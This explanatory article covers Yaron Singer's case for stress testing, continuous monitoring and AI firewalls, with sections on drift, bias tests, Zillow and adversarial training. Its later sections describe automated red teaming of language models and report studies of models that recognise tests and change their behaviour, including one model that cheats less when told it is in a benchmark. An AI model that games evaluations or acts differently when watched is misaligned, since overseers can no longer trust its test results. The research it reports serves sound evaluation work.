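# Yaron Singer's case for continuous validation and stress testing of AI models

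## Singer's research and why he expects deployed models to fail

Yaron Singer is an Israeli computer scientist who argues that AI models in everyday use often give wrong answers without crashing or raising a warning, so nobody notices right away. He proposes continuous validation, in which companies test a model automatically before deploying it, then keep testing it and screening its inputs for as long as it runs.

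Singer studied mathematics and computing at Tel Aviv University and went to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007 for a doctorate on algorithms that work with limited information. He took a break to run Bidwave, a startup that tried to find the most influential people on social networks, and in 2011 he joined a four-person machine-learning research team at Google. Harvard hired him in 2013. *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, an interview in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist from about the start of 2022, implies that he had tenure by 2018, but Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* dates the approval to 2020. In 2019 he and a former student, Kojin Oshiba, founded Robust Intelligence to sell tests and protection for AI models. Cisco, the network-equipment company, bought it in August 2024. Harvard Magazine listed him in 2025 as Cisco's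 vice president of AI and security, as does UC San Diego's undated event page *A Look at AI and Security with a Data Scientist*.

### Predictions and decisions

A trained model is software whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from examples rather than from a programmer. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match the examples closely enough on average, and the model then applies those numbers to new cases. Its output is a prediction, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent or how many minutes it will take to travel a stretch of road. A decision is the action that a person, or more often a conventional algorithm, takes based on such predictions.

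Singer illustrates the difference with driving apps. In "How To Make AI Safer & More Reliable," a 2023 episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem*, he explained that a model first predicts the travel time from each intersection to the next, and an algorithm then picks the route with the lowest total. When the host asked whether this should make people trust Google Maps less, Singer said that from a mathematical perspective it should.

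His doubts about this pairing go back to his startup. The system looked elegant but gave wrong answers, and he could not prove that its method was sound, though he felt he should be able to. At Harvard he studied the problem and gave dozens of talks on what he called an "inconvenient truth" about algorithms and machine learning. The abstract of an early lecture at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, *Some Limitations and Possibilities Toward Data-Driven Optimization* (2015), states the question: if there are guarantees on predictions, what guarantees follow for decisions? Singer saw two reasons good predictions might not lead to good decisions. A data set may be large enough to learn from but not to choose well, or small estimation errors left by the learning may ruin the choice. He and his co-authors proved a theorem about each.

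### Two impossibility theorems

Both theorems concern picking a limited number of items from a long list. Suppose the items are people who might spread a message, and the value of a group is the size of its combined audience, with shared followers counted once. If two people have 1,000 followers each and 400 in common, the pair's value is 1,600. Mathematicians call a function that assigns values this way a coverage function. Formally, each item i covers a set Tᵢ of points, each point a has a weight w(a), and f(S) is the total weight of all points that at least one item in the group S covers.

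Each further item adds less value as the group grows. This property, called submodularity, makes a simple greedy method work. The method repeatedly adds whichever item raises the group's value most. If it can use the true value of each group, it always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best possible value.

*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) studies algorithms that cannot look up the value of any group they choose. Such an algorithm sees only past examples, which are groups drawn at random from some source, each with its value, and must use them to pick a good group of at most k items. Coverage functions can be learned from a polynomial number of these examples, meaning a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the list's length n. That is enough to build a stand-in function that is nearly right on most further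 groups from the same source. But whatever the source, no algorithm, however long it runs, can use polynomially many examples to guarantee more than a fraction 2^(−Ω(√log n)) of the best value, where Ω hides a constant. This fraction shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer, so no fixed percentage of the best value can be guaranteed for lists of every length.

The proof constructs a function that is easy to learn but can't be used to choose a good group of items. It splits the list into blocks of k items, plus a remainder of "masking" items. In the one good block, the items have nearly separate audiences, so the whole block has a high value. In every bad block, the audiences overlap heavily. A small random group contains only a few items from any block, and the construction gives those few exactly the same value whether the block is good or bad. A large random group contains so many masking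 items that they already cover everybody, which again hides the difference. Only a group with many good items and few masking ones would reveal the good block. Random examples practically never include such a group, so a learner can predict almost every example correctly and still have to guess which block to take.

*Submodular Optimization under Noise* (Hassidim and Singer, 2016) studies the effect of small errors. The algorithm can query the value of any group S of items, but each answer can be off by a fraction ε, putting it anywhere between (1 − ε)f(S) and (1 + ε)f(S), where f(S) is the true value. If an adversary picks the errors, no algorithm choosing from n items can guarantee a fraction of the best value better than O(n^(−1/2+δ)), for any fixed δ below one half, even with e^(n^δ)/n queries. This holds even if the errors are only one percent. For a million items, n^(−1/2) is one thousandth.

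In *Eliminate AI failures*, an episode of the Practical AI podcast from the end of 2021, Singer said he had studied whether good algorithmic decisions are possible with imperfect models, "and the answer is mathematically no". He said that the work met resistance and that some of the papers took three or four years to get published, but that Leslie Valiant, a Harvard colleague who founded much of learning theory, supported it.

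### From the theorems to practice

That "no" is stronger than the theorems justify. They are worst-case results, showing that some function or some pattern of errors defeats every algorithm. They don't establish how often such cases occur in insurance or advertising. They also concern very large numbers of items. If the hidden constant in the bound for coverage functions were one half, the bound would still allow an algorithm choosing from a million items to reach about a fifth of the best value, which is poor but not a collapse.

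Balkanski and colleagues also proved that a simple method works when each item appears in the examples independently of the others. For each item, the method compares the average value of the examples that contain it with the average value of those that don't, then selects the k items with the largest differences. When the items' values simply add up, the selection comes arbitrarily close to the best choice. When their values overlap, the method guarantees about (1 − c)² of the best possible value, where c, the curvature, measures how far the function is from simple addition. For example, the guarantee is about 64 percent of the best value when the curvature is 0.2.

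Hassidim and Singer found something similar for random errors that are independent across groups. Asking about the same group twice gives the same wrong answer, but averaging over many similar groups makes the errors largely cancel. For choices of more than two items, the full 63 percent guarantee then holds again. Later work by others, *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020), avoids the impossibility result by using examples that contain information about the function's structure.

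The errors of real models probably fall between adversarial and independent. Attackers seldom cause them, but a model that misjudges one customer tends to misjudge similar ones.

Route planning is one of the easy cases, because a route's travel time is the sum of the times for its segments. If every segment's prediction is within 10 percent of the truth, so is every route's, and the chosen route takes at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times as long as the best one. Hassidim and Singer note that their impossibility result does not apply to additive functions. A driver may still have good reason to worry about one segment where the prediction is wildly off, such as a closed bridge, but that is an ordinary prediction error that can be explained without a theorem.

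None of this mathematics shows that testing helps either. In the example of the list with the hidden good block, a tester who checked the learned function against fresh examples from the same source would almost always pass it, because its predictions there are right. The function is wrong about a choice that nobody has tried yet. To find that error, the tester would need true values for unusual groups, which is exactly the information that was missing. The positive results are a case for better algorithms and better-chosen data.

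Singer's case rests more on a simpler argument, which he made on Data Brew, a podcast from the software company Databricks. He said that machine learning by definition aims to do well on average and is not supposed to handle outliers and worst cases. He agreed that developers also do not judge a model by its worst prediction. But the decisions that people most want to prevent are usually the odd cases. This supports testing, because a tester can look for odd cases that don't show up in an average score.

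### How deployed models go wrong

Most of the failures Singer describes from practice are simple data errors. Someone enters a year of birth instead of an age, or a price in yen when the model expects dollars. He told Calcalist that a sensible airfare is between $100 and $2,000. At the early 2022 rate of roughly 115 yen to the dollar, a $500 ticket becomes 57,500. On What's Your Problem, he described a mix-up of this kind at the travel company Expedia and said that his customers find such errors all the time.

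No program crashes, because 57,500 is a valid number. The model returns an answer in the usual format, and the next system acts on it. This is a silent failure, a wrong output that triggers no crash or warning. Ordinary input checks do not catch it. Singer said on Data Brew that these checks can confirm that an age is a number, but they also pass an age of one million, because recognizing that as absurd requires knowing how ages are distributed in the data.

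In an unsigned announcement of its $30 million funding round, Robust Intelligence described a class of fraud-detection models that gave entirely different results depending on whether a single text field was in capitals. Nobody had tampered with the data, which came from several sources that wrote the field in slightly different ways. The company named no vendor and gave no count of wrong decisions, so the size of the problem is unknown, but Singer mentioned the same sort of confusion to Calcalist.

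One likely cause is that many models treat each distinct string as a separate category, so "Visa" and "VISA" have nothing in common. A spelling absent from the training data is then an unseen category, which is also on Singer's list of causes, and the model's response to it may be close to arbitrary. Singer blames much of this on undocumented assumptions. For example, a developer assumes that the data never contains capitals and hands the model to another team without writing that down. Singer said that nobody would read such a document even if it existed.

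A model can fail even when every entry in its data is correct. One cause is distribution drift, which Singer calls "a fancy way of saying my data has changed". Real-world data stops resembling the data the model was trained on, as happened to the property company Zillow when the pandemic upset the housing market. Bias is harder to see, because a model can score well overall while it treats one group badly. In its announcement, Robust Intelligence attributes bias to training data that favours some populations, and says it leads lenders and insurers to wrongly turn people away. Singer said on Practical AI that a team that does not test for bias will not discover it.

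The remaining cause is adversarial input, which somebody designs to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* (2019) explains the principle with a credit score. The model in effect draws a line between outcomes, and an applicant close to the line can change one figure, such as the ratio of debt to total credit, just enough to cross it. The article also reports work at Harvard Medical School in which a little engineered noise, invisible to the eye, changed a model's correct "benign" reading of an image to "malignant" with 100 percent confidence. Singer was then working on a defence that uses several classifiers, so that an attacker cannot know which one is in use at a given moment.

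### One risk, several algorithms

Singer groups accidental failures, such as those caused by typing errors, with deliberate ones, such as fraud. He said on Practical AI that the difference does not matter to the business, because the loss is the same whether an attacker fooled the model or a pandemic changed the conditions. It does matter to engineers, because protecting a model from drift takes different algorithms than protecting it from adversarial input. One company may need both kinds of protection, since its fraud team faces opponents every day while its forecasting team worries about changes such as rainy weather.

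The idea of risk unites these causes. On What's Your Problem, Singer split risk into the likelihood of something bad and the impact if it happens, which risk managers commonly multiply. A bad value in a field the model doesn't use has no impact and can wait, but even a rare error in a model that approves loans needs prompt attention. He thought that generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images on request, had raised both factors. Strange inputs are far more likely when hundreds of millions of people type whatever they like, and a model that writes code, looks things up in databases or places orders can do damage without a person in between.

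The product is a weaker measure of risk from attackers than from accidents. A misprint that breaks a model once in a million entries stays rare, but an attacker who finds the same weakness can use it every time, so past frequency becomes a poor guide to future likelihood. Singer's insistence on separate algorithms allows for this on the technical side, but a company that ranks its risks by a single score could still miss it.

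His ambitions for the remedy have become slightly more modest. In 2023 his company's stated mission was to eliminate AI risk, though he acknowledged that it would be striving for that forever. In 2025 he told Harvard Magazine that AI's vulnerabilities can never be fully resolved and that society will accept some of the added risk. The article's author had once worked for Robust Intelligence.

### What Singer fears and what he does not

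On What's Your Problem in August 2023, Singer said people worry too much about job losses and "killer robots", because AI is "very limited" and in no way a replacement for human intelligence. He was troubled by blind belief in AI, especially for critical decisions in fields such as health care, finance and national security. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard colleague, had made much the same argument in early 2019. In Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence*, she advised people to stop thinking about robots taking over and to fear dumb systems that pass for smart ones.

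Singer counted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, among the professors who know AI's limits and share his fears. But Hinton's statements in spring 2023 do not match that description. When he left Google in May, he told *The New York Times* that machines might overtake human intelligence far sooner than he had thought, and that he also worried about lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Later that month he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both men thought the public misjudged AI, but Hinton was largely concerned that people underrated it.

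Models have become far more capable since 2023 and now work through long programming tasks with little help, so Singer's description of them as "very limited" is no longer a good reason to be relaxed about jobs. His worry about overtrust has held up better, because people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right, and its remaining mistakes may then go unnoticed for longer.

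## Stress testing a model before it is deployed

Programmers have long had ways of finding errors before users do. A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the programmer expects. In test-driven development, programmers write the tests first and then write code until it passes them. In fuzzing, a tool generates inputs, usually random ones, and runs the program on them to try to break it. Fuzzing doesn't require the programmer to supply expected answers.

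Singer wants the makers of AI models to adopt these habits. *Catching edge cases in AI*, Jeremie Harris's summary of a podcast interview with Singer, reports Singer's view that AI developers now waste time hunting for silent errors, much as software engineers did in the 2000s. Harris describes Robust Intelligence's business as building fuzzers for models.

Singer conceded on Data Brew that models are harder to test than ordinary programs. An engineer can read code, split it into parts and work out what each part should do. A model is a statistical object, often trained by somebody else, and an engineer can't tell what it will do by reading its parameters. It may not even give the same output twice, and the set of possible tests "seems infinite". Writing good tests means developing algorithms that fool the model. Singer thought a team could do this given enough time, but he, who was selling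 such tests, expected companies to buy them rather than have their data scientists spend six months or so writing their own.

When a fuzzer tests ordinary software, a crash shows that it has found a bug. A model can fail without crashing, so the tester needs another way to recognize a bad output. One way is to start from records with known answers. Another is to make a change that should not matter, such as putting a name in capitals, and check that the output stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it makes the endless set of possible tests more manageable because one rule covers many inputs. Denny Lee, who co-hosted the Data Brew episode, said that people who check business data had also learned to use representative tests instead of testing every combination. Testers can do this if they know which tests are representative.

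### Why a good score is not enough

Developers usually judge a model on a held-out test set, data kept back from training. On Data Brew, Singer advised setting targets for the rigour of the work as well as for accuracy. According to Robust Intelligence's unsigned *Product Overview*, accuracy on clean held-out data may be enough during development, but after deployment the developers no longer control how data reaches the model or which larger system uses its output.

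Corrupted data can cause errors that barely change a model's accuracy score. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of clean records, but in use one record in 1,000 has a corrupted field that makes the output wrong. Accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice on a dashboard.

### A stress test, step by step

For a stress test, Robust Intelligence asks the customer for a reference set of clean training data and an evaluation set that resembles the data the model will receive in use. Correct answers, called labels, are optional but allow more tests. The customer also supplies a short program that takes an input and returns the model's prediction. The tests treat the model as a black box, sending inputs and recording outputs, so they work regardless of how the customer built it. If the customer provides stored predictions instead of the model, the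 software estimates the effects statistically. If the customer provides neither, it can only examine the data.

The next step is to alter one feature of a record and leave the rest alone. Singer's example on Practical AI was a model that predicts whether somebody will earn more than $100,000 next year, given a record in which a 36-year-old's age has become 1985, the year of birth. An invented hospital model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model calculates the probability p that a patient will need hospitalization as follows:

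ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4 + 0.05 × age

The left side is the log-odds, which expresses a probability as a number between minus and plus infinity. At age 36 the right side is −2.2, which gives a probability of about 10 percent. Even at age 90 the probability is only 62 percent. With 1985 in the age field, the right side is 95.25, and the probability is so close to 100 percent that most software would print it as 100.

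The third step is to measure this change. The altered record would affect other models less. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, might check whether the patient is over 75 and would then treat an age of 1985 like any other old age. The data alone would not show this difference, so the tester has to run the altered record through the actual model.

A type check would accept an age of 1985 because it is a whole number. A rule that limits ages to a sensible range would catch the error, and Robust Intelligence's *Text Classification Tests* includes one that infers the range from the data, which is 0 to 121 in its example about age. A hospital could write that rule in one line, so automation helps mostly by covering hundreds of fields that nobody has thought about. A range rule would still miss a clerk typing 63 instead of 36, because 63 is a plausible age, even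 though the mistake triples the invented model's risk estimate to about 30 percent.

The fourth step is to rate the problem's severity. The company's score combines how common the problem is in the reference data with its effect on the model, measured as the loss of performance or, where there are no labels, the change in predictions. The reference data is supposed to be clean, so a mistake that first appears after deployment may be absent from it and look rare. Some of the tests deal with this by inserting bad values on purpose.

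Finally, the software combines the results into a report. It can also generate a model card, a short document about the model and its test results for use inside or outside the company. The team then has to decide whether to retrain the model, clean its inputs or accept the weakness.

### What the product tests for

Robust Intelligence's *Test Categories* lists eleven kinds of test.

| Category | What the tests check |
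|---|---|
| Model performance | Whether the model scores well enough and is not getting worse |
| Subset performance | Whether it does equally well on different parts of the data |
| Subset performance degradation | Whether its results on any part have worsened |
| Drift | Whether the evaluation data differs from the reference data, and at what cost to performance |
| Abnormal inputs | Whether the evaluation data contains enough odd values, and whether they harm performance |
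| Transformations | How the model and the software around it handle odd values that the tester inserts |
| Data cleanliness | Whether the data is consistent and complete |
| Bias and fairness | Whether the model discriminates by protected features such as gender, race or disability |
| Adversarial | The largest change in output that a small change in input can cause |
| Data poisoning detection | Whether the data contains corrupted samples |
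| Evasion attack detection | Whether inputs show signs of an attempt to fool the model |

Most of these tests resemble quality control more than fuzzing, since they compare data sets or groups without changing the inputs. The transformation and adversarial tests do change inputs, as do some of the bias tests, including one that swaps masculine pronouns for feminine ones and checks what the model does.

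### Hidden assumptions and bias

Singer sees tests as a replacement for the documentation that developers never write. If putting a field in capitals changes the output, the model was relying on lower case, even if nobody knew it. On Data Brew, he said tests can also show whether a model treats an input as a number or a unique identifier. Before deployment, the team checks these assumptions against the data the model will receive.

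On Practical AI, Singer described software that tests for bias by going through every category in the data and looking for differences in predictions, false positives and false negatives. Customers found flaws they had not known about, some of them in categories that the law does not protect.

Robust Intelligence's *Model Tests* defines fairness in several ways, which can conflict. Demographic parity compares how often the model gives each group a favourable answer. By default, each group's rate must be at least 80 percent of the best-treated group's. Equalized odds compares error rates. For example, each group should have the same chance of approval among people who would repay a loan, and likewise among people who would not.

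Suppose that 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B would repay a loan, and that a lender's model approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 10 percent of those who would not, in both groups. The model passes the equalized-odds test. But it approves 58 percent of group A and 34 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.59, so it fails the parity test. The documentation recommends parity when the user believes the rates ought to be equal even if they differ in practice, which is a moral or legal judgement that the software cannot make.

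A model may still rely on race or gender after those fields are deleted from the data, because other fields can act as proxies for them. One test trains a simple model to predict the protected feature from the remaining fields. If it predicts well, the main model may be relying on that feature indirectly. Another test checks how the model treats people who belong to two protected groups at once, since it can treat women and members of a minority acceptably on average but still treat women in that minority badly. This test covers only pairs, so it could miss a problem confined to a combination of three features.

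Singer's point that untested bias stays hidden applies to every other kind of flaw. "You discover whatever it is that you test for", he said on Practical AI. Passing every test shows only that a model withstands the problems somebody thought to include. A vendor with many customers can collect more of these problems than a single team can, which is a fair argument for buying the tests, but the vendor's list will also be incomplete.

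### The NTT DATA case

Robust Intelligence's most detailed public example is *How NTT DATA Uses RIME to Increase Model Performance by 70%* (2021), a case study about a Japanese IT services company. RIME was Robust Intelligence's testing product. NTT DATA had a model that compared a proposed logo with more than 500,000 registered trademark images and returned similar ones, so that a business could check for a clash before applying.

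The stress test ran the model on altered images. Colour changes hardly affected it, but its results got worse when the images were rotated or contained certain kinds of noise. Robust Intelligence then built an AI firewall, software that corrects inputs before they reach the model. The firewall included a noise remover trained on NTT DATA's own images. The company says the noise remover clearly beat a standard tool from the OpenCV library, but describes the comparison as qualitative.

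The case study attributes an improvement of "almost 70%" in search performance to the firewall, not the stress test. It doesn't give the measure, the starting point or the number of images. A 70 percent gain could mean a rise from 50 to 85 percent correct, or from 10 to 17. It also matters whether the test images were ordinary uploads or had noise added on purpose, because a filter designed for a certain kind of noise will do well on images full of it. No independent evaluation appears to exist.

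The two weaknesses are more believable than the headline figure because anyone with access to the model could check for them by rotating some logos. NTT DATA's Eiji Yoshida praised the product mainly for making a previously manual quality check more efficient and uniform. That is a smaller claim, but it may be reason enough to buy the product.

### Testing language models

From March 2023, posts on Robust Intelligence's *The AI Security blog* increasingly cover language models, starting with an attack on GPT-4. Testing these models is different because a prompt can be any text, whereas a loan application has a fixed number of fields that a tester can change one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten pieces, though most of them are gibberish.

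Robust Intelligence used automated adversarial testing, which it calls algorithmic red teaming. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. According to the company's *Identify model vulnerabilities with AI Validation*, the software sends thousands of inputs to a model, and another AI system analyzes the answers. The tests span more than 150 security and safety categories and check for four types of failure: harmful content, leaks of private information, false or off-topic answers, and loss of service or runaway computing costs.

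If a test spread 3,000 inputs evenly over 150 categories, each category would get only 20. Even if the model answered 20 randomly chosen prompts well, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Well-aimed attacks find weaknesses faster than random prompts do, but when they find none, there is no simple way to turn that result into a failure rate. With the hospital model, a tester could subtract one probability from another. Here the test relies on an automatic judge that makes errors of its own, so a report of no failures may mean only that the judge missed them.

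### Does a passed test predict anything?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that test results cannot guarantee how a deep learning model will behave later. They compare model tests with car crash tests. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds. Engineers can use this law to predict the results of crashes they have not tested. Deep learning has no comparable theory, so nobody can say which test cases represent the rest.

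They illustrate this with a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes a set of test questions in which, by accident, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A model that refuses anything containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it will still explain how to build a bomb if a child asks without using that word. They think a bigger test set would not solve the problem, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes end up fitting the quirks of the test. They would require human oversight for high-risk uses and warning labels for the rest.

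The objection goes too far when it rejects benchmarks of any size. Statistics can support predictions without a theory of causes. Doctors, for example, prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding why it works. Similarly, if a model makes no errors on 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use, its error rate on such requests is very probably below 0.1 percent. But this estimate holds only while new requests resemble the old ones and nobody has tuned the model to the sample. It is weak evidence about failures under changed conditions or attack, which are among those Singer worries about most, so the objection does apply to his case.

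Stress testing can show more than a fixed benchmark about why a model produces an output, because changing an input is a small experiment on the output's causes. A tester who removed "help" from the dangerous requests and ran them again would immediately see that the toy model relies on that word. But someone would have to think of that word, or a program would have to try many rewordings of every sentence.

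Some critics would rather prove that certain failures cannot happen. *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough* (Somani, 2026), an opinion piece by a technology founder, recommends formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a system can do within stated limits. Such a proof is easy for the invented hospital model: if ages can only run from 0 to 120, the log-odds cannot exceed 2, so the predicted risk cannot pass 88 percent. For large language models, Stanovsky and colleagues consider such proofs intractable, even for a property as simple as always starting a sentence with a capital letter. For now, developers of these models have to rely largely on testing, which can miss failures.

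### Models that recognize tests

A newer objection is that a language model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) reports that models often say they recognize a test, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour as a result. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went within months from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level. Watching models closely may not make up for misleading tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

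A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior to pass. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, so the results made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

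In a small experiment, adding one line to the prompt made a model from the AI company Anthropic look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. When the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of "agent behaviour", the model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

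The models Singer started with do not behave differently when they are tested. A fraud detector that sees only the fields of a payment treats the same record the same way wherever it comes from. Language models can respond to signs of a test by changing their behavior, which is a serious problem. The change can raise or lower their scores, so testers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Artificial inputs may make the bias worse, since an odd or contrived request is itself a sign of a test.

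Developers can build tests from real requests, which makes the tests harder to tell from ordinary use. They can also run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, as peralice did. This is Singer's one-feature alteration with the hint as the feature, and a large change in behaviour is itself a failure. But if the model already treats both versions as possible tests, the comparison may show no difference.

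## Testing and filtering after deployment

A stress test evaluates one version of a model on one dataset. Singer argues that the result becomes outdated because the model and the data both change after deployment and attackers keep finding new methods.

Changes in data can make a model less accurate even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a lender's model judges young borrowers well and older ones badly, and most of its test records came from young borrowers. If the share of older borrowers then grows, the error rate rises, even though the model still gives the same answer for any given record.

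Singer said on Practical AI that Databricks already let its users retrain models automatically, and he expected that within a few years most retraining would happen without a person involved. A company with hundreds of models might have thousands a year later, too many for people to examine each new version. Retraining can correct drift, but it can also teach a model bad behavior. Singer's example was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter, where users fed it racist slurs until it repeated them.

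According to a profile of Robust Intelligence by its investor Sequoia Capital, the company found that businesses often fine-tune ready-made language models, training them a little further for their own purposes. It also found that this exposed the models to new security risks. The original maker's safety tests do not cover the altered version.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* similarly argues that government evaluators now test a fixed model, so their result holds until the next update, but a model that keeps learning while people use it changes too continuously for a result to stay valid. Singer would rely on even a fixed model's result for less time, since the model's inputs can change between updates. How much less depends on what the model is used for. A model that reads X-rays from one machine may receive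 much the same data for years, while a fraud detector faces opponents who react within days.

### Reading the logs

Singer recommends testing models continuously after deployment. A deployed model usually stores its inputs and outputs in a log, which can be as simple as a spreadsheet. The testing software reads each new file and tests it. User requests don't pass through the software, so it can't slow the model down or take it offline. Singer said on Practical AI that installation takes two hours, and that many customers run the software on their own premises because their data is too sensitive to send elsewhere.

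In its unsigned documentation, Robust Intelligence describes continuous testing as the stress-testing framework applied repeatedly over time. Customers upload their logs by hand or on a schedule, and can add the true outcomes if they have them. The software then alerts them to drift or signs of an attack.

Continuous testing shortens silent failures but does not prevent them, because it runs separately from the model and checks each answer only after the model has given it. If a lender uploads its log every night, a bad decision may be a day old before anyone hears of it.

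### How to measure drift

One common measure of drift is the population stability index, or PSI, which banks have long used to monitor credit scores. The tester divides a feature such as age into bins and compares the share of records in each bin during training, eᵢ, with the live share, aᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

If a bin has grown, both factors are positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative. Each product is therefore zero or more, and changes in different bins cannot cancel out. Here is an invented lender whose customers have become older:

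| Age | Training share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.208 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.029 |
| Over 60 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.220 |

The total is about 0.46. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 warrants an alarm. But small samples can raise the PSI by chance. With ten bins and only 100 live records, it averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed. A company that checks 200 features every week, each with a one percent chance of a false alarm, will get about two false alarms a week.

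The population stability index (PSI) measures only how much the data has changed, so the tester still has to check, as in a stress test, whether the change harms the model. Checking features one at a time also misses changes in how the features combine.

A more serious gap is that the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. If interest rates rise, borrowers of the same age and income may default more often. The PSI of every input would then be zero even though the model's predictions were wrong. To detect this, the lender needs to know who defaulted, which may take months. Until then, it can watch for drift in the inputs and predictions, but it can't measure the model's accuracy on new loans.

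### Could a drift test have saved Zillow?

Singer's main example of drift is Zillow, which used price predictions to buy homes that it then renovated and resold. He told Calcalist that Zillow's models relied on data from before Covid-19 and failed in the pandemic market. "Our firewall could have detected the failure in advance", he said.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the workforce at roughly 8,000, which meant about 2,000 job losses. Zillow also wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. For 2021, Zillow Group (2022) reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million on its homes business. Profits elsewhere reduced the company's net loss to $528 million.

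Zillow's own account partly supports Singer. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices. He told investors that the observed error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", the property news site Inman (2021) reported. The chief economist of the research firm Zonda described similar trouble, saying in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models".

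The timing fits Singer's version less well. The pandemic reached the United States in early 2020, more than a year and a half before the closure. On its earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) described misses in both directions, from 5.76 percentage points in its favour in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected 5 to 7 points against it in the fourth. The market slowed in between. According to Bank of America data in Fortune (2021), year-on-year growth in sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 fell from 48 percent in May 2021 to about 3 percent. A model trained entirely on pandemic data could have missed that slowdown as well. Singer also told Calcalist that homes stayed on the market longer during the pandemic. In the boom of 2021, however, they generally sold faster.

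A drift test would probably have raised an alarm, because sales growth of 48 percent is far from normal. But the alarm would have come in the spring, when the errors were making Zillow money. A buyer who knows that the market looks unusual still doesn't know whether prices will be higher or lower in six months, which is what Zillow had to predict.

Zillow's feedback from sales was slow. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so it learned the resale price of about one home for every three it bought. Shortages of labour and supplies had delayed renovations and closings, and testing the pricing model would not have solved that problem.

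An early alarm could still have given Zillow good reason to buy fewer homes for a while, though Zillow might have ignored it. Singer's claim is untested, since Zillow was not his customer. By 2023 he put it more carefully, saying on *What's Your Problem* that his company believed Zillow's failure was an AI problem. He added that another, unnamed property company had used the product and found drift and dirty data that distorted its model's results.

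### How the AI firewall works

Continuous testing checks a model's answers after it has produced them, while an AI firewall is meant to prevent bad answers. Singer said the customer puts the firewall between the data and the model by adding one line of code.

The firewall uses stress tests to identify the model's weaknesses, running them in the background if the customer has not already done so. It then scores each new record by how likely it is to cause a wrong prediction. Singer explained on Data Brew that the score has to account for the model as well as the data, to avoid false alarms over harmless errors.

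When a score is bad, the firewall can alert somebody, block the record or replace the suspicious value. Singer suggested replacing a year of birth in the age field with the most common age. Suppose that is 45 and the patient is 36. The invented hospital model from the previous section would then give a risk of 15 percent instead of the correct 10. That is far better than 100 percent but still wrong, and if the firewall makes the change without telling anyone, the result is another silent failure. Blocking is safer when somebody is available to correct the record.

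### Should protection be separate from the model?

Singer uses the term "decoupling" for the idea behind the firewall. One team builds the model and another protects it, just as programmers don't write a new antivirus program for every application. The arrangement also suits companies that buy models they cannot retrain. The separation is incomplete because a firewall trained on one model's weaknesses may not suit its successor, so each retraining calls for new stress tests.

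Singer also argues that building the protection into the model makes it much less accurate. In adversarial training, developers add adversarial inputs with the correct labels to the training data. Singer said on Practical AI that this cuts an image classifier's accuracy from 98 to 37 percent, and he called the loss "just a mathematical fact". On Data Brew he qualified the 37 percent figure with "I think", and he didn't name a study on either show.

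Published results show a much smaller loss of accuracy. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT reported in 2018 that adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from about 95 to 87 percent. Under attack, the retrained model classified about 46 percent of images correctly, while the ordinary one got almost all of them wrong. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues reached about 85 percent on ordinary images and 57 percent under attack. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had raised these figures to about 94 and 74 percent.

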